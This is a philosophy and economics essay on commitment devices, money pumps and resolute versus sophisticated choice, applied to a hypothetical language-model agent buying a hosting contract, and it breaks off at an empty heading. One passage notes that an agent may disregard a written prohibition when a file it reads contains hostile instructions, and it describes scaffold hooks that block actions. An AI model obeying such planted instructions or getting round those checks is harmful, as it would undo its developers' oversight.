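# Commitment Devices, Resolute Choice and Scaffold-Enforced Consistency in AI Agents

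## Sequential choice, money pumps and agent scaffolds

A commitment device is an arrangement by which someone removes or penalises some of their own later options. People use such devices when they expect that they would otherwise abandon a plan. For instance, a saver who tends to spend whatever is at hand can put money into an account that charges for early withdrawal. The alternative is to rely on resolve to carry out the plan. Philosophers and economists study both strategies in the theory of dynamic choice, which concerns decisions spread over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the typical problem as a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly, even though each choice seems to serve them well.

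Software agents that run on language models can face a similar problem. These agents work through a task in many steps. Their developers often keep the agent's goals, plans and rules in files, or write separate programs that block certain actions. A plan in a file resembles a resolution, and a program that blocks departures from it resembles the restricted savings account.

### Preferences, plans and ways of choosing

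An agent prefers X to Y if it ranks X above Y, all things considered. A program's preference can simply be whichever option its selection rule returns when it compares the two. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) treats preferences as rankings of prospects, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. A final outcome is a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about. For example, a contract with fully known terms is a sure prospect because it has one possible outcome, while a contract with a provider that may go bankrupt has at least two.

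Expected utility theory is the standard account of how preferences over prospects should fit together. It requires a function *u*, which gives each outcome *o* a number, such that an agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when

Σ *u*(*o*) *p*<sub>X</sub>(*o*) ≥ Σ *u*(*o*) *p*<sub>Y</sub>(*o*),

where *p*<sub>X</sub>(*o*) is the probability of *o* in prospect X. For prospects with finitely many outcomes, four axioms entail the theory. Completeness requires the agent to rank any two prospects, if only as equals. Transitivity requires that if X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then X ranks at least as high as Z. Independence requires that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. Continuity excludes, among other things, refusing even the tiniest risk of a disaster for the sake of some gain.

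A decision tree is a diagram of sequential choices, with a node for each choice and a branch for each option. A plan specifies a branch at every node the agent would reach by following the plan. An agent is dynamically consistent if it carries out the plan it earlier judged best, provided it has learned nothing unexpected since. An agent that drops a provider after an unforeseen outage is not being inconsistent, because it is responding to new information.

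Theorists distinguish four ways of choosing in a decision tree. A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the only one. A naive agent starts on the plan that looks best now, without asking whether it will follow the plan through. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices by reasoning back from the end of the tree, and uses those predictions to choose now. A resolute agent follows a plan it has adopted, even where it would have chosen otherwise without the plan. Philosophers disagree about what could make resolute choice rational.

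### An agent that buys hosting

Suppose a company asks a language-model agent to buy a web-hosting contract. Three are on offer, each rated from 1 to 3 for speed and reliability.

| Contract | Price | Speed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 2 | 1 |
| B | $20 | 1 | 3 |
| C | $30 | 3 | 2 |

The agent compares contracts two at a time and prefers the one that wins on more criteria. A beats B on price and speed, B beats C on price and reliability, and C beats A on speed and reliability, so the agent's preferences are cyclic. Gustafsson notes that May gave an example with this structure in 1954, and that majority voting can produce the same cycle even when each voter's ranking is transitive.

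None of the three comparisons looks foolish on its own. The cycle arises because the rule counts wins regardless of their size. An agent that gave each contract a single score and always chose the contract with the higher score could not have cyclic preferences.

A fourth option, A-minus, is contract A with a $1 fee, for a total of $11. It is worse than A on price and equal on everything else. It is still better than B on price and speed, as A would be with any fee below $10. Gustafsson calls such an option a souring of A, meaning that it is just like A except that it is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about. He argues that whenever someone prefers X to Y, there should be a souring of X that they still prefer to Y, because a strict preference must have some margin.

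The company starts with contract A. A broker will make up to three offers, each conditional on the agent's having accepted the one before. The company pays only for the contract it ends up with, plus any fee. First the broker offers to replace A with C. The agent chooses myopically, prefers C to A, and accepts. The broker then offers B in place of C, and the agent accepts again. Finally the broker offers A in place of B for a $1 fee. The agent prefers A-minus (A with the fee) to B and accepts. The company now has its original contract but has paid $11 for it, instead of the $10 it would have paid if the agent had refused the first offer. If the broker starts again, the agent will make the same choices and the company will lose another dollar.

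This is the standard money pump, a series of offers, known in advance, through which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. The first published example, by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes in 1955, has the same form, with academic posts in place of hosting contracts. The agent must know the offers in advance because a broker with private information can take money from a perfectly coherent buyer, and such a loss would not be evidence about the buyer's preferences. The size of the loss does not matter. On Gustafsson's account, the pump tests whether a set of preferences is rational, and the test does not depend on brokers who make such offers being common.

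The hosting agent loses its dollar partly because it never looks ahead. Sophisticated choice would avoid the loss in this sequence, although a rearranged sequence can still exploit an agent that uses it. Naive choice does not reliably prevent the loss even here, because the agent's preferences form a cycle. Before the first offer, the agent prefers C to A, B to C, and A to both B and A-minus, so none of the four possible endings is best.

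Gustafsson considers a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some rival beats both it and everything it beats. This rule excludes A-minus, because A beats both A-minus and B, the only contract that A-minus beats. A, B and C all remain permissible. A naive agent may therefore set out to get B and accept the first two offers. Once it has B, it can only keep B or pay to trade it for A-minus. A is no longer available to rule out A-minus, so the agent pays.

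### Four sources of inconsistency

Preference cycles are one of several ways a sequence of choices can go wrong, and an agent does not always have a plan that a commitment could protect.

The most familiar problem comes from preferences that change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who consistently plans to save for retirement but, at each chance to save, prefers one more small indulgence. People give extra weight to rewards that are near, so as a small reward approaches, they can come to prefer it to a larger, later one. A hosting agent would show the same pattern if it ranked B first on Monday for its reliability, then ranked the cheaper A first by Friday without learning anything new about either.

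Cyclic preferences, by contrast, need not change over time. The hosting agent ranks every pair of contracts the same way at the last offer as at the first. Its preferences conflict with one another at a single moment, and the sequence of offers only exposes the conflict.

Incomplete preferences have gaps, where the agent prefers neither of two options and is not indifferent between them. The hosting table can also produce gaps if the agent prefers one contract to another only when the first is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The agent then has no preference between A and B. If it were indifferent, adding a $1 fee to A would make it prefer B, but it still cannot rank A-minus against B, even though it prefers A to A-minus. It might swap A for B and then B for A-minus without ever choosing an option it ranks below the one it gives up. Unlike the agent with cyclic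 preferences, it could also stop at B without going against its preferences.

Violations of the independence axiom are harder to see, since the preferences can be stable, complete and free of cycles. The best-known case is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two pairs differ only in an 89% chance of an outcome that both options share, which is $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second.

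To turn this into a sequence, suppose the game has an 89% chance of ending at once with nothing. Otherwise the player chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Beforehand, planning to gamble gives a 10% chance of $5 million and planning to play safe gives an 11% chance of $1 million, so the player judges gambling the better plan. Some players with these preferences will also prefer the certain million to the gamble once that choice arrives, although the Allais preferences do not by themselves imply this. These players abandon the plan even though it allowed for the game continuing and their preferences have not changed.

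Dynamic consistency means keeping to the plan one judged best, which requires having judged some plan best. The retirement saver and the Allais player each rank a plan first at the outset and later depart from it, so a device that holds them to it enforces their own judgement. An agent with gaps in its preferences may have no best plan, but it can still identify some plans as worse than others. In the hosting case it can rule out finishing with A-minus, and a commitment could enforce that. The agent with cyclic preferences can also see that A-minus is worse than A, but it has no other earlier judgement to protect. If it binds itself to keep A, it commits to a contract that it already ranks below C. The commitment may save the dollar, but it cannot be defended as carrying out the plan that the agent judged best.

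### Scaffolds, external state and two kinds of commitment

A language model takes in text (and sometimes images) and returns an output. It cannot sign a contract or, by itself, keep a task going between calls. The software around it does that. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. "Scaffold" is another name for this layer. Some writers reserve it for the part that developers assemble before the model runs, but Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that the software keeps rebuilding that part during a run, so the distinction is hard to maintain.

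In outline, the hosting agent's scaffold first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will see at that step, made up of the company's request, any standing instructions and the broker's latest offer. The model then asks to use a tool, which is an action the scaffold makes available, such as accepting an offer. The scaffold may check this request against a set of rules. If the request passes, the scaffold runs the action, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating the process until the task ends. The model and the scaffold therefore jointly produce what an observer would call the agent's choice, and changing either can alter it.

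The context has a limited size. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the software summarises a conversation as it nears the limit, and may lose instructions given only in the conversation. The main file of project instructions remains available because the software rereads it from disk. An agent's external state consists of the goals, plans, rules and records kept outside the model in this way, for the scaffold to read back or check at later steps. The hosting agent's external state might consist of a file with the line "keep contract A" and a log of the offers it has refused.

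Such a line can be advisory or mandatory. If the scaffold only places it in the context, it is an advisory commitment, which the model reads but can depart from. Gertler and colleagues classify persistent instructions this way, and add that a mandatory check needs some control outside the model's discretion. According to the developer's own guidance, Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026), the model will follow a written prohibition most of the time, but can fail to in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains hostile instructions.

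An enforced commitment is a plan or rule that software checks before an action runs, blocking the action if it departs from the plan or rule. In Claude Code, developers can write one as a hook, a handler that the scaffold runs at a fixed point. According to Anthropic, a hook can receive the details of a tool request before the tool runs, block the action, and return a reason to the model. For the hosting agent, a few lines of code could block any request to replace contract A. The boundary between the two kinds of commitment is not sharp, because some hooks pass the decision to a language model. The scaffold then guarantees that the check happens, but the result depends on a model's judgement.

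Suppose the company installs the simple version, which refuses every replacement. The broker's offers now fail, and the company keeps A for $10. But the agent's selection rule is unchanged, so it will still pick C if the company asks it to compare A with C. The question is whether commitment devices, in people or in software, can make an agent dynamically consistent and immune to money pumps, or only restrain an agent that remains as incoherent as before.

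## Planning with foresight

The hosting agent lost its dollar because it chose myopically. An agent that knows the whole sequence of offers in advance can instead start from the last one. It works out what it would choose there, takes that choice as given, and does the same for each earlier offer until it reaches its current choice. Sophisticated agents choose by this procedure, which is called backward induction.

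### Reasoning back from the last offer

The agent would accept the broker's last offer, A in place of B for a $1 fee, because it prefers A-minus to B. Accepting the second offer, B in place of C, would therefore leave it with A-minus, while refusing would leave it with C. C is faster and more reliable than A-minus, so the agent would refuse. The first offer is then a choice between ending with C and keeping A, and the agent accepts because it prefers C.

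A sophisticated agent therefore trades once and stops. The company gets contract C for $30 and pays no fee. It spends more than it would have on A, but the agent ranks C above A, and the company has not paid for something it could have kept for free. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) shows that such an agent avoids the money pump however many contracts the cycle contains and however many rounds the broker plans, provided that a refusal ends the offers. If the agent accepts the first offer, it has correctly predicted the final outcome, so it must prefer that outcome to keeping its current contract.

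The method assumes that only the options still open matter to a choice, an assumption Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. When the agent considers the last offer, it compares A-minus with B and gives no weight to having once held A without a fee. Some defenders of resolute choice reject this assumption because they think an earlier plan can affect what is rational later.

Backward induction is older than the debate about money pumps. Gustafsson points to an early use by Cayley in 1875, and to von Neumann and Morgenstern's work of 1944. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, applied the idea to people who foresee that they will abandon their spending plans. Such a person can precommit, by arranging now for later choices to follow present wishes. If that is impossible, the person can look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow",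 a strategy Strotz called consistent planning.

Pollak (1968) and Hammond (1976) distinguished sophisticated from naive choice, a distinction later writers adopted. Pollak also found that naive and sophisticated people save the same amounts if their utility is logarithmic, so behaviour alone does not always show whether someone has foreseen their own lapses.

### A pump that works against foresight

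Schick argued in 1986 that an agent who foresees the later offers can stop trading, and many philosophers came to accept this as an answer to money pumps. Rabinowicz accepted it too until 1997, when he found a sequence that also exploits sophisticated agents. His version has three rounds and a persistent broker, who repeats any refused offer in the next round.

The company's final contract now depends only on how many offers the agent accepts. If it accepts none, the company keeps A. One acceptance leads to C, two lead to B, and three lead to A-minus. The agent will accept any offer in the last round, because it prefers the new contract and no more offers follow. It will also accept in the second round, because refusing would lead to a contract it likes less, either B instead of A-minus if it accepted the first offer or C instead of B if it didn't. In the first round, then, accepting leads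 to A-minus and refusing leads to B. The agent prefers A-minus, so it accepts all three offers and the company pays the fee.

This argument depends on forecasts of what the agent would do after a mistake. If accepting the first offer is rational, an agent that has refused it has chosen irrationally once and has some reason to doubt its later choices. Suppose the agent expects that it would blunder and end with C after accepting the first offer, but would choose well and end with B after refusing. It prefers B to C, so it should refuse. Accepting is then irrational, so the predicted blunders would occur only after an irrational move. This forecast can be ruled out only by requiring the agent to keep trusting itself after choosing irrationally, and Gustafsson finds that requirement implausible.

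*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids the difficulty by rearranging the offers. The company again starts with A. The broker makes up to three offers, and this time an acceptance ends the sequence.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 to keep A | A-minus | B (forecast) | Accept |
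| 2. Replace A with B | B | C (forecast) | Accept |
| 3. Replace A with C | C | A | Accept |

The agent reasons from the bottom row up. At the third offer, it would take C over A, so refusing the second offer would lead to C. It prefers B to C, so it would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would therefore lead to B. The agent prefers A-minus to B, so it accepts the first offer and pays $1 to keep a contract that it could have kept for free by refusing all three.

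Gustafsson and Rabinowicz prefer this sequence, the Upfront Money Pump, because the choice that backward induction recommends always ends the problem. They therefore need only the weaker assumption that the agent is rational, and trusts that it will be rational later, at any point it can reach by choosing rationally. They assume nothing about points it could reach only by a mistake.

The argument is a proof by contradiction. Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. The agent then reaches the second offer still rational and still trusting itself. Suppose that refusing the second offer is also rational. The agent would then expect to take C at the third offer, but it prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer cannot be rational. The agent would therefore take B at the second offer. Refusing the first offer thus leads to B, which the agent likes less than A-minus, so that refusal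 cannot be rational either. Paying the dollar is rational for an agent that otherwise expects to end up with B.

No such proof is available for the persistent broker. Accepting his first offer leads to further offers. The weak assumption guarantees that the agent would handle these well only if accepting the first offer was rational, which is what needs to be proved.

The loss can be much larger than a dollar. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A even when the preferred contract carries a fee one cent higher than the other, however high the fees already are. The hosting agent meets this condition because one cent never changes which contract is better on two criteria. The broker can then prepare a long series of offers, each costing one cent more than the next. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the series back through about a hundred million offers, to an opening offer of $1,000,000.02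 to keep A. By the same reasoning, the agent accepts this first offer, and the broker never makes the others.

The older view has persisted nonetheless. Gustafsson (2024) restates the argument against it in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, and cites works from 2020 and 2022 as signs that the point had "not quite caught on yet".

### Replies to the upfront pump

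One could defend the agent's payment on the grounds that, at the first offer, the agent has no way to make itself refuse B later. It therefore cannot secure A for free, and a dollar is an acceptable price for avoiding B. Gustafsson agrees that the payment seems rational given the agent's preferences, but he objects to the preferences themselves because their cycle would lead the agent to trade A away. Another reply is that the agent could resolve to refuse every offer and keep to that plan, but it would then be replacing sophisticated choice with resolute choice.

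Ahmed (2016), in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, proposes a rule of self-regulation. As Gustafsson states it, an agent should avoid, where it can, any option from which permissible choices could lead to an outcome it would not choose directly, that is, in a single choice among the outcomes of all the available plans. If the hosting agent chose directly among A, A-minus, B and C, Gustafsson's permissive rule for cyclic preferences would allow any of them except A-minus. Paying the dollar leads straight to A-minus, so a self-regulating agent refuses the first offer.

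Gustafsson answers that the proof by contradiction applies to this agent too. The agent still prefers A-minus to B and, if rational, will still take B at the second offer, so refusing the first offer remains irrational. Ahmed replies that the agent avoids exploitation even if backward induction shows it to be irrational. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant, because he is asking whether rationality permits cyclic preferences. Ahmed also suggests that the agent should evaluate the first offer differently, by holding its later choices fixed and taking an option whose outcome it would choose from among the outcomes of all the available sequences. Gustafsson objects that this is basically self-regulation again, and so assumes what is in dispute.

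Gustafsson's answer about rationality seems right, since a rule that saves money does not by itself justify the preferences that made the rule necessary. But a company that only wants to keep its dollar could still give its agent Ahmed's rule, which would work in this sequence.

Self-regulation would not help in some other sequences. In Cantwell's problem, the agent first picks one of three pairs: A with a fee, or B; B with a fee, or C; and C with a fee, or A. Whichever pair it picks, it then takes the contract with the fee, although a different pair offered the same contract without one. Self-regulation cannot prevent this, because every opening choice leads to the same outcome.

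But it is doubtful that Cantwell's problem counts as exploitation. An agent that began with A may finish with C and a fee, which it prefers to A, and the broker may have to give up a contract to collect his dollar. Ahmed raised this objection, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz agree. Gustafsson has since proposed a version with additional fees and uncertain events, which he argues does exploit a self-regulating agent.

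In 2000, Rabinowicz accepted that cyclic preferences are exploitable but doubted that this makes them irrational. He compared them with the beliefs of someone who expects to be brainwashed into being too sceptical of some claim. This person has good reason to distrust their future opinion, yet a bookmaker could offer them bets, some now and some later, that each look favourable at the time and together guarantee a loss. Rabinowicz held that this kind of vulnerability counts against an attitude, but that one also has to ask how well grounded the attitude is. His 2020 paper with Gustafsson leaves open whether being exploitable makes cyclic preferences irrational.

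### Present bias and the price of a restriction

The hosting agent's preferences stay the same throughout. Foresight has another use for agents whose preferences change as time passes, and a common model of such change is present bias. In the version set out in a textbook chapter, *Sophisticated present bias*, a payoff available now counts in full, while a payoff *x* that is *k* periods away counts for

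*βδ*<sup>*k*</sup>*x*.

The factor *δ* represents ordinary impatience and applies once for each period of delay. The factor *β* applies only once, to any payoff that is not immediate. With *β* = 0.5 and *δ* = 1, the agent values every future payoff at half what it would be worth now, regardless of the delay.

Suppose this agent can have 60 on day 1 or 100 on day 2, and makes the final choice on day 1.

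| | 60 on day 1 | 100 on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value on day 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Value on day 1 | 60 | 50 |

On day 0 the agent halves both payoffs, so it prefers to wait for the 100. On day 1 the 60 is immediate and counts in full, while the agent still halves the 100, so it now prefers the 60 even though it has learned nothing new.

A naive agent assumes on day 0 that its preferences won't change, so it plans to wait for the 100 but takes the 60 on day 1. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will take the 60 if free to. On day 0, it therefore values leaving the choice open at 30 and being forced to wait at 50, so it would pay up to 20 that day to be forced to wait. It would agree to pay up to 40 if the payment were due on day 1, because it halves future costs too. The naive agent would pay nothing, since it already expects to get the 100.

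According to *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Strotz was the first theorist to explain the need for commitment this way. He traced it to non-exponential discounting, where the relative weight of two future dates can change as they draw nearer. Others had already noticed people paying to restrain themselves. The economist Alfred Marshall, for instance, observed that poor people preferred to buy coal or alcohol in small amounts at retail prices rather than stock up at home more cheaply.

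Even if the agent can't buy such an arrangement, foresight can still change what it does, for better or worse. The textbook chapter gives an example of each, using the same values of *β* and *δ*. In the example where foresight helps, an agent with a library fine can pay $10 today, $15 next week or $25 the week after. The naive agent plans to pay next week, then puts it off again and pays $25. The sophisticated agent foresees the second delay, so it compares $10 today with a future $25, which it counts as $12.50, and pays today.

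In the other example, the agent can watch an acceptable film today, a good one next week or a great one in two weeks, worth 6, 10 and 16 respectively. The naive agent plans to wait for the great film but gives in next week and watches the good one. The sophisticated agent knows it would give in next week, and it values the good film at only 5 today, so it watches the acceptable film now. Because of its foresight, it sees the worst of the three, although it would most like to wait for the great film, which it values at 8 today. It would give up as much as 2 today to be sure of seeing the great film.

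In both examples, the agent can predict its lapse but cannot prevent it. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, considered self-control the essence of the problem and complained that economists had discussed dynamic inconsistency and precommitment without dealing with it directly. The agent can still use its prediction to plan. Williamson (2024), in *Managing Temptation*, recommends plans that anticipate moments of temptation, and supports habits that limit how often a person reopens a decision. But something has to make the person follow the plan when the temptation arrives.

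The broker's opening offer in the upfront pump is a commitment device that costs $1. Accepting it removes the two later offers, and the hosting agent accepts because it predicts that it would not refuse B. The hosting agent, which ranks no contract first, pays only to avoid B, whereas the present-biased agent would pay to get the outcome it ranks first on day 0.

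## Sticking to a plan

Sophisticated agents predict their future lapses and plan around them, while resolute agents carry out the plan that looked best at the outset. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice in work published in 1985 and in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. The book deals largely with people who violate the independence axiom, such as those who make the typical choices in the Allais paradox.

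### Three ways to play the Allais game

Before the Allais game starts, the player prefers the plan to gamble, which gives a 10% chance of $5 million, to the plan to play safe, which gives an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose that if the game continues, the player then prefers the certain $1 million. A resolute player gambles anyway, as planned.

In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito reviews an example that McClennen used to compare resolute choice with the alternatives. McClennen's prizes were $2,400 and $2,500, but the same extra step fits the Allais game. Before the draw, someone offers to replace the game with a lottery that has an 11% chance of $1,000,001 and an 89% chance of $1. This offer pays a dollar more than playing safe whatever happens, but the player still prefers the plan to gamble.

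| Way of choosing | Side offer | If the game continues | Prospect at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Refuses | Takes the million | 11% chance of $1,000,000, otherwise nothing |
| Sophisticated | Accepts | (no further choice) | 11% chance of $1,000,001, otherwise $1 |
| Resolute | Refuses | Gambles | 10% chance of $5,000,000, otherwise nothing |

The naive player turns down the side offer, planning to gamble, but then takes the million instead, so it always ends up with a dollar less than it refused. The sophisticated player foresees this and accepts the offer. Only the resolute player gets the prospect that all three ranked first at the start.

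### Branches that are out of reach

The main obstacle to resolute choice is decision-tree separability, the assumption behind backward induction that only the options still open matter. In McClennen's version, an agent partway through a tree should choose as it would if it faced the same options with no history.

Howard Raiffa's 1968 version of the Allais game, which Lotito also describes, shows what a resolute player has to deny. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball pays a fixed prize, and a white ball lets the player choose between the certain million and the gamble. At 8:55 the player announces what it will choose if the ball is white. It draws at 9:00 and chooses at 9:05. Raiffa asked whether the choice should depend on the size of the orange prize, and whether the announcement at 8:55 should differ from the choice at 9:05.

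A player who answers no to both questions must announce the same choice whether an orange ball pays $1 million or nothing. A player with Allais preferences announces the certain million when orange pays $1 million and the gamble when orange pays nothing, so it has to answer yes to one of the questions. If it abandons its plan, its choice differs from its announcement. If it is resolute, the two agree, but what it takes after drawing a white ball depends on what an orange ball would have paid.

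McClennen generalized this by listing conditions on sequential choice that together imply the independence axiom, so an agent that violates the axiom must give up at least one of them. Naive players give up dynamic consistency, and resolute players give up separability. Sophisticated players give up the condition that an agent chooses the same plan whether it settles the whole plan in one move or carries it out step by step. The sophisticated Allais player would choose the gamble if it could fix everything in a single move, but it can't, so it takes the side offer.

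The economist Mark Machina defended the resolute answer in 1989. He argued that a risk the player has already run is gone in the sense that the player has consumed it, which does not make it irrelevant. When the game continues, his player still compares the complete lotteries it faced at the start. If *V* is the function that ranks lotteries for this player, it gambles because

*V*(10% of $5 million, 90% of nothing) > *V*(11% of $1 million, 89% of nothing),

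and this inequality is as true after the draw as before it.

Lotito treats Machina's model as substantially equivalent to McClennen's, and the two lead to the same choices. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, points out that they differ psychologically. Machina's player needs no willpower because it still prefers the gamble when it has to choose, whereas McClennen's resolve can take effort.

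### Acting against a preference

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice seems plausible as an answer to money pumps only until someone spells out how it works. He distinguishes six accounts of it and tests them mainly on the upfront pump, where a resolute hosting agent would plan to refuse the $1 fee, then B, then C, and so keep A for free.

On one account, the agent's preferences don't change (Gustafsson cites Gauthier 1996 and Buchak 2013). At the third offer it still prefers C to A, but it refuses C because it planned to. Gustafsson considers this irrational. He argues that a proper description of the outcomes includes everything the agent cares about, so if it prefers C all things considered, it has no reason to keep A.

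David Gauthier replies that the agent does have a reason to follow the plan, because the plan serves its ends. Without the plan, it would have paid the dollar and finished with A-minus, and even at the third offer it prefers A to A-minus. Gustafsson, citing Michael Bratman, answers that this is a good reason to adopt the plan but not to follow it later. By the third offer, A-minus is no longer available. The agent can only choose between A and C, and it prefers C.

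McClennen offered a related defence in terms of earlier and later selves. As Etchart-Vincent explains, he thought a person could be resolute when the self that makes the plan and the self that carries it out can both expect to gain. Each gives up some immediate satisfaction because it sees that they will otherwise lose a shared benefit.

The upfront pump meets this condition. The agent's preferences never change, so at every stage it would rather end with A than with A-minus. The Allais game with the side offer fits less well. If the player had accepted that offer, it would have received $1,000,001 for certain once the draw let the game continue, and by then it prefers that to the gamble. Its later self therefore makes a sacrifice for the earlier one. Bratman's point applies even in the upfront pump, since the later self would do even better by taking C.

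Warren Quinn's self-torturer is a man attached to an electrical device with 1,001 settings. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up. Yet he would rather be at setting 0 than in agony at setting 1,000, so his preferences form a loop. If he follows them week by week, he ends up at a setting he finds completely unacceptable. In discussing this case, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposal by Andreou (2023) that would, if correct, undermine the assumption that preferences settle what it is rational to do.

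Andreou argues that rationality depends on how a person appraises outcomes as well as which ones they prefer, and that someone whose preferences form a loop can still appraise some outcomes in it as acceptable and others as unacceptable. The self-torturer could then have a reason to stop at a bearable setting even though he prefers one more step. Such appraisals might also help the hosting agent in the ruinous version of the upfront pump, where it pays over a million dollars for an ordinary contract. They seem less useful against a $1 fee, because an agent that finds A acceptable at $10 will presumably find it acceptable at $11.

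### Changing the preference

An agent can avoid acting against its preferences if it changes them when it adopts the plan. The hosting agent would come to rank A above A-minus, B and C, so none of the broker's offers would tempt it. Gustafsson finds this account in McClennen's work of 1985 and 1990. He agrees that the agent would escape the loss, but thinks the account concedes the argument, because cyclic preferences still seem irrational if an agent has to give them up to avoid exploitation. Similarly, once the Allais player comes to prefer the gamble to the certain million, it no longer has the pair of preferences that threatened its plan.

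Gustafsson also objects that the original upfront pump doesn't include the option of reshaping one's preferences. Refusing the first offer differs from refusing it while also reshaping them, so if the agent can do either, the decision tree needs a separate branch for each. Adding a large enough penalty to the branch with the new preferences makes the agent rank that branch below the others, so the agent faces the original pump again. Gustafsson makes the same objection to the constraint account, on which an agent that adopts a plan can no longer depart from it.

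The best case for revision concerns gaps in preferences. People have never compared most of the prospects they could face, so it seems reasonable for them to form a ranking only when a choice requires one. Gustafsson replies that a person has a gap if they would still rank neither prospect at least as high as the other after comparing them, so not having compared them yet is not enough. He concludes that if people must fill such gaps to escape a money pump, the gaps are irrational.

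He gives a similar answer to experimental evidence that people eventually refuse money-pump trades. In his view, someone who changes their preferences after losing money has learned the lesson of the money-pump argument. But as with Ahmed's rule, a company that only wants to keep its dollar could still welcome the change.

### Writing the plan into the outcomes

In 1997, McClennen suggested another account, in which the agent keeps its ordinary preferences but also has a second-order preference for being steadfast, which motivates it to follow its plans. The hosting agent would still prefer C to A, but its wish to be steadfast would outweigh that preference. Gustafsson, following Katie Steele, objects that the agent's overall preferences should already include any concern for steadfastness, since they are supposed to rank outcomes by everything the agent cares about.

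A defender can accept this and describe the outcomes more finely. At the third offer, the agent then chooses between "A, having kept to the plan" and "C, having abandoned it", and prefers the first. This agent technically respects separability, because the relevant history is now part of the outcomes it can still reach. The finer description may also block the pump, since a broker may be unable to build a tree in which the agent has the preferences the argument needs if each outcome contains information about the rest of the tree.

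But an agent could make any sequence of choices look consistent if there were no limit on how finely it could describe outcomes. Gustafsson sets the limit by treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. He then argues that it is irrational to care about keeping to a plan for its own sake. By the third offer, any reasons the hosting agent had for its plan no longer apply. Even when it made the plan, it preferred choosing C over A at that offer.

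The agent might instead care about not being pumped. In the standard pump, the broker finally offers to return A for $1, and by then the agent can no longer keep A for free. Gustafsson regards that loss as a sunk cost, which should not affect the choice between A-minus and B. He acknowledges that the philosopher Robert Nozick denied that people should always ignore sunk costs, but sides with a published rebuttal.

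The upfront pump is harder for Gustafsson, because the agent has lost nothing when it considers the first offer. He answers that after refusing this offer, the agent can no longer be pumped, so it would choose as before and take B at the second offer. Since it can predict this, it should already count A as lost. His reasoning seems weaker here than in the standard pump, because the agent still holds A when it decides. The preference would also block the payment. The agent would refuse to pay the dollar and then accept B, leaving the company with a $20 contract it did not start with.

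Machina's best-known example supports the idea that unreachable branches can matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright. She tosses a coin and Abigail wins. In Etchart-Vincent's retelling, Benjamin then asks for another toss. His mother still prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat outright, but she refuses because he has already had his chance. Her refusal seems rational.

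Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness. Giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from giving it to her without one, so the mother doesn't have to give weight to unreachable branches as such. This explains the mother's choice well, but to use the same defence, the Allais player would need a comparable reason to care about an 89% risk that it has already escaped.

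On Gustafsson's remaining account, an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. Such an agent would still take C at the third offer, so the account matters mainly for agents with incomplete preferences.

### Whether resolve is possible

Even if resolute choice is rational, people may not be capable of it. In an example Peter Hammond gave in 1976, someone is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. They would most like to take it for a while and then stop, and would rather never start than become addicted. Once they have started, however, they will prefer to continue. A naive person becomes addicted, a sophisticated person never starts, and a resolute person does best by taking the drug and stopping in time. But anyone who wrongly believes they are resolute will start the drug and end up as badly off as the naive person.

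Some critics doubt that people can form such a resolve at all. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983, a billionaire offers someone $1 million for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon that would make them ill for a day. The payment depends only on the intention at midnight, so by the afternoon there will be no reason to drink, and anyone who knows this will find it hard to form the intention sincerely. Jon Elster raised a related doubt. People who try directly to fall asleep or be spontaneous tend to fail, and the same may be true of people who try to be resolute.

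Etchart-Vincent finds both arguments too strong, partly because of the psychologist George Ainslie's work on private rules. People who adopt a private rule treat each temptation as a test of the whole rule's credibility, because a single lapse sets a precedent that makes further lapses likely. This helps explain how people keep resolutions, but it also removes much of what was controversial. A rule's credibility affects what a person can still expect to achieve, so someone who protects it can respect separability. Private rules also work only when temptations recur, so they don't help an Allais player who plays once and has no record to protect.

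Resolve can also require a lot of computation. An agent that gives up separability can't simply reason backwards from its last choice. Etchart-Vincent notes that it may have to compare an enormous number of complete plans, although Machina's method of updating preferences offers a way to avoid this.

### Naive, resolute and sophisticated subjects

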